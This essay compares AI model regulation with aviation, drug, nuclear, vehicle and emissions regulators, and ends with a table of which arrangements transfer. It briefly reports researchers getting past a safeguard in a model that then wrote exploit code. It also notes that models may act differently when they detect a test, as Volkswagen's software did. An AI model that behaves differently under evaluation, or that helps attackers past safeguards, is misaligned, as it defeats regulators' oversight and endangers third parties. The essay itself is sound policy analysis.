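A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, and a manufacturer normally may not alter an airliner between its own tests and the FAA's. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, its tools and the filters around it every week, and any of these changes can affect what users can do with the model. Other companies also build the model into their own products, which the developer may never see.

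Regulators of older products also have to decide when a changed product counts as new. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for retesting but doesn't say what they should be. Anthropic would require developers to publish a new report on a model's abilities and tests when they release a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area, or when they materially weaken a model's safeguards. Including safeguards is sensible, because a model with its filters removed is a different product to its users.

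The 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company judge which changes are material. Boeing expanded MCAS in steps, and nobody at the FAA reassessed the whole system. The NRC's rule on accident calculations is better because it adds small errors and changes together and requires a prompt report once the total is large enough. An AI regulator could compare each update with the last version it fully tested, so that a series of small improvements would trigger a retest once they added up to a large one.

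### No agreed measure of safety

NHTSA specifies how much force a car's roof must withstand. The NRC limits the temperature of fuel cladding, and researchers in a cancer trial can count how many patients are alive after five years. Khan writes that AI testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward AI that improves itself. Even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they have not settled on methods.

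OpenAI proposes that the government center develop the measures with the developers' help. The center can hardly avoid this, since most people with the relevant skills work at those companies. But Khan points out that whoever writes the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous. She wants the government to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. Hassabis would start with tests written in consultation with developers and later add secret ones, which developers couldn't train their models to pass.

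Without an agreed measure, self-certification can't work as it does for cars, because companies would have no written standard to certify against. A regulator could still review evidence case by case, as the FDA does, but it would need more expert staff, and its decisions would be easier to challenge as arbitrary.

### Harm that other people cause

Most aircraft and drug tests measure how the product performs when people use it as intended, with some allowance for mistakes. AI testers also have to consider people who try to get around the safeguards and switch tactics when one fails.

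The June shutdown of Anthropic's models began when researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard in one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic says they only asked it to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then placed Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, under export controls. According to TechCentral, Anthropic disputed how serious the incident was, showing that less capable rival models could do the same. Unlike the FAA reviewing a new wing, an AI regulator therefore has to ask how much a model adds to what attackers can already do.

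Nuclear security is a closer precedent than nuclear safety. The NRC has long tested the guards at power plants by staging mock attacks, and teams that try to break a model's safeguards do similar work. The FDA limits who may prescribe a risky drug, much as some developers give only approved organizations access to a model's strongest hacking abilities. The FDA can accept serious side effects when the patient who runs the risk may also benefit. That reasoning is much weaker for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because the patients there never agreed to the risk.

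### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight because its customers had no copies of the models. Nobody could have done that if the company had published the weights or someone had stolen them.

Published weights also weaken most of what regulators do after approval. Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents when other people run its model on their own machines, so a duty to report incidents would in practice exempt open models. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country, but he doesn't explain how an American body would make a Chinese developer submit one. Some of China's leading developers publish their weights on principle.

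Testing before release is therefore more important for open models than for closed ones, and the rules can reasonably differ. But strict rules for open models also hinder outside research, because researchers can examine published weights much more thoroughly than a model behind an interface. For closed models, the regulator also has to check that the company protects the weights from theft. Anthropic and OpenAI both propose such security requirements.

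### Disasters too rare to show up in a test

If a test of *n* independent cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular reaction, the true rate of that reaction could still be as high as about one in 1,000. This is why the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

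AI testers can run far more trials than drug testers, because running a model a million times is far easier than recruiting a million patients. A million runs without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about three in a million. But if people used the model 100 million times a day, that rate would still allow up to about 300 failures daily. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers look for cases that testers missed, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

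Aviation and nuclear regulators rely on calculation to assess the risk of very rare disasters. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected at most about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests can't show a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Reactor vendors model accidents with computer codes that they have compared with experiments such as LOFT. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting from small tests how an AI model will act in untested situations.

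Tests give better evidence of safety when a model lacks a dangerous ability. If experts working hard with a model can't get it to complete the main steps of a serious cyberattack, that is decent evidence that amateurs won't manage it soon. Once the model can complete those steps, the developer must instead show that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and a finite number of tests is much weaker evidence for either claim.

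### Rules that change more slowly than models

AI developers release new models far faster than the FAA certifies new aircraft, so the tests would soon be out of date. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Khan warns that an agency can't rewrite binding requirements whenever it likes, because American law requires it to give notice, take comments and explain its reasons. Defining the terms can also take years. Khan expects the same trouble with "critical safety incident" as with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government. Four years after that law passed, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

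The EPA has avoided much of this since the Volkswagen case. Its rules set the pollution limits, but the agency changes how it drives the cars in tests without telling manufacturers. An AI law could similarly require companies to submit their models and set the grounds for stopping a model, but let the testers choose the tests. Companies would have less warning about the tests, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

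Deciding when to test is a harder problem. The FAA and the FDA can wait until a company wants to sell, because an unsold airplane harms few people. AI developers use their new models internally first, including to build the next ones. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own evaluation, which a rule about public release would not have covered. The FDA's control over human trials is a better precedent because it applies before the first volunteer takes the drug. Amodei's November principles rest on the same reasoning, although he doesn't cite the FDA for it.

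### Borrowing the information instead of the license

In a 2024 report on lessons from the FDA, the AI Now Institute viewed the comparison with AI more favorably than Carpenter and Ezell did that year. It argued that the agency is most valuable for the information it forces companies to produce. Drug makers run large trials because they can't sell their drugs without them, and the results have taught doctors and researchers a great deal about medicines in general. On this view, an AI regulator could be useful before anyone agrees on what a passing score is.

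The two arguments are largely compatible, because Carpenter and Ezell's objections mostly concern the decision to license, and a duty to test and disclose doesn't need a single endpoint. Some American states have started with disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

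The drug industry's record suggests that companies shouldn't write the public account of a product's testing by themselves. When the FDA rejected drugs, the sponsors' press releases left out most of its criticisms. Khan sees the same risk in OpenAI's blueprint, where the developer writes both the safety framework and the report and decides what to redact. She proposes a fixed list of what the report must contain and a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator. Under Anthropic's framework, an outside evaluator would read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions were justified.

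It is less certain that disclosure works when the regulator cannot refuse approval. A legal duty backed by fines can probably make a company disclose what it already knows. The FDA's veto also makes companies run studies they would rather not pay for, because unanswered questions delay the sale. A regulator that can only publish information would need a separate power to order particular tests.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Only one of the four problems they address is safety regulation within a country. The others are the early governance of a powerful technology, international security, and international agreements. Hatz concludes that the comparison can still help where the technologies differ, for instance by showing which approaches failed.

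In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrowed more directly, proposing hazard levels for AI based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Matching the safeguards to the danger is a good principle and spares small developers, but deciding which level a model belongs to is difficult. Officials can weigh nuclear material, but they would have to infer a model's hazard from the tests whose reliability is in dispute. The proposal allows six months for writing the levels, which looks optimistic.

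### What transfers

The table grades the older regulators' main arrangements. "With changes" means an AI regulator could use the arrangement after changing the feature named in the last column.

| Arrangement | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal power to demand a product for testing** | Yes | Developers can refuse or withdraw under voluntary agreements. |
| **A regulator separate from the promoter, with a duty to publish** | Yes | The conflict comes from an agency's duties, whatever the product is. |
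| **Resident inspectors (NRC)** | Yes | Only a few companies build the most capable models, and some of the danger arises before release. |
| **Confidential filing of trade secrets** | With changes | Stolen weights are more dangerous than stolen drawings, so testers may have to work at a secure site. |
| **Approval of a fixed design (FAA)** | With changes | Retesting has to depend on how far a model and its safeguards have changed. |
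| **Delegation to company employees (FAA)** | With changes | Employees would need a legal duty to tell the government what they find. |
| **Company-run tests with a plan filed in advance and full data (FDA)** | Yes | Complete logs let a tester recompute the scores and repeat a sample of the runs. |
| **Approval based on one agreed endpoint (FDA)** | No | Nobody has agreed on a result that shows a general-purpose model is safe. |
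| **Self-certification to objective standards (NHTSA)** | No | The standards do not exist. |
| **Buying the product anonymously (NHTSA)** | With changes | A developer can alter a hosted model after the test, so testers must keep checking. |
| **Unannounced variations in the test (EPA)** | Yes | A model can recognize a familiar test, as Volkswagen's software did. |
| **Predicting rare accidents by calculation (NRC)** | No | No validated theory connects small tests of a model to its behavior in a disaster. |
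| **National laboratories and standing expert bodies** | With changes | The laboratories have the secret knowledge, but some also work with developers. |
| **User fees (FDA)** | With changes | About five companies would supply most of the money, so each would have a lot of influence. |
| **Deadlines with a default rule** | With changes | Automatic release is much riskier when the developer publishes the weights. |
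| **Recall and withdrawal after sale** | With changes | Withdrawal works overnight for a hosted model and hardly at all for published weights. |
| **Special pay and direct hiring** | Yes | Congress can pay AI specialists as it already lets the FDA pay scientists. |
| **Reliance on a foreign regulator's assessment** | With changes | The second regulator needs the exact version, the settings and the logs. |
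| **Mutual recognition of approvals** | No | The AI institutes issue no approvals and have no common standard for them. |

The grade for delegation is the most debatable. A government with very few specialists might prefer to keep company employees out of official decisions altogether, as the House investigators' account of Boeing would suggest. Because there are only about five leading developers, Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself, and that this might be faster than building a private industry of certified assessors. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many products for officials to handle. AI may reach that point as new versions and internal uses multiply, and Khan considers a mixture of government and private assessment reasonable.

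Some of the refusals could change as testing improves, though not necessarily all at once. Testers can already stage a cyberattack on a simulated network and see how far a model gets, which is closer to a car's roof-crush test than anything they have for loss of control. Congress could authorize binding standards one risk at a time, starting with hacking, while requiring only disclosure and inspection for the rest.
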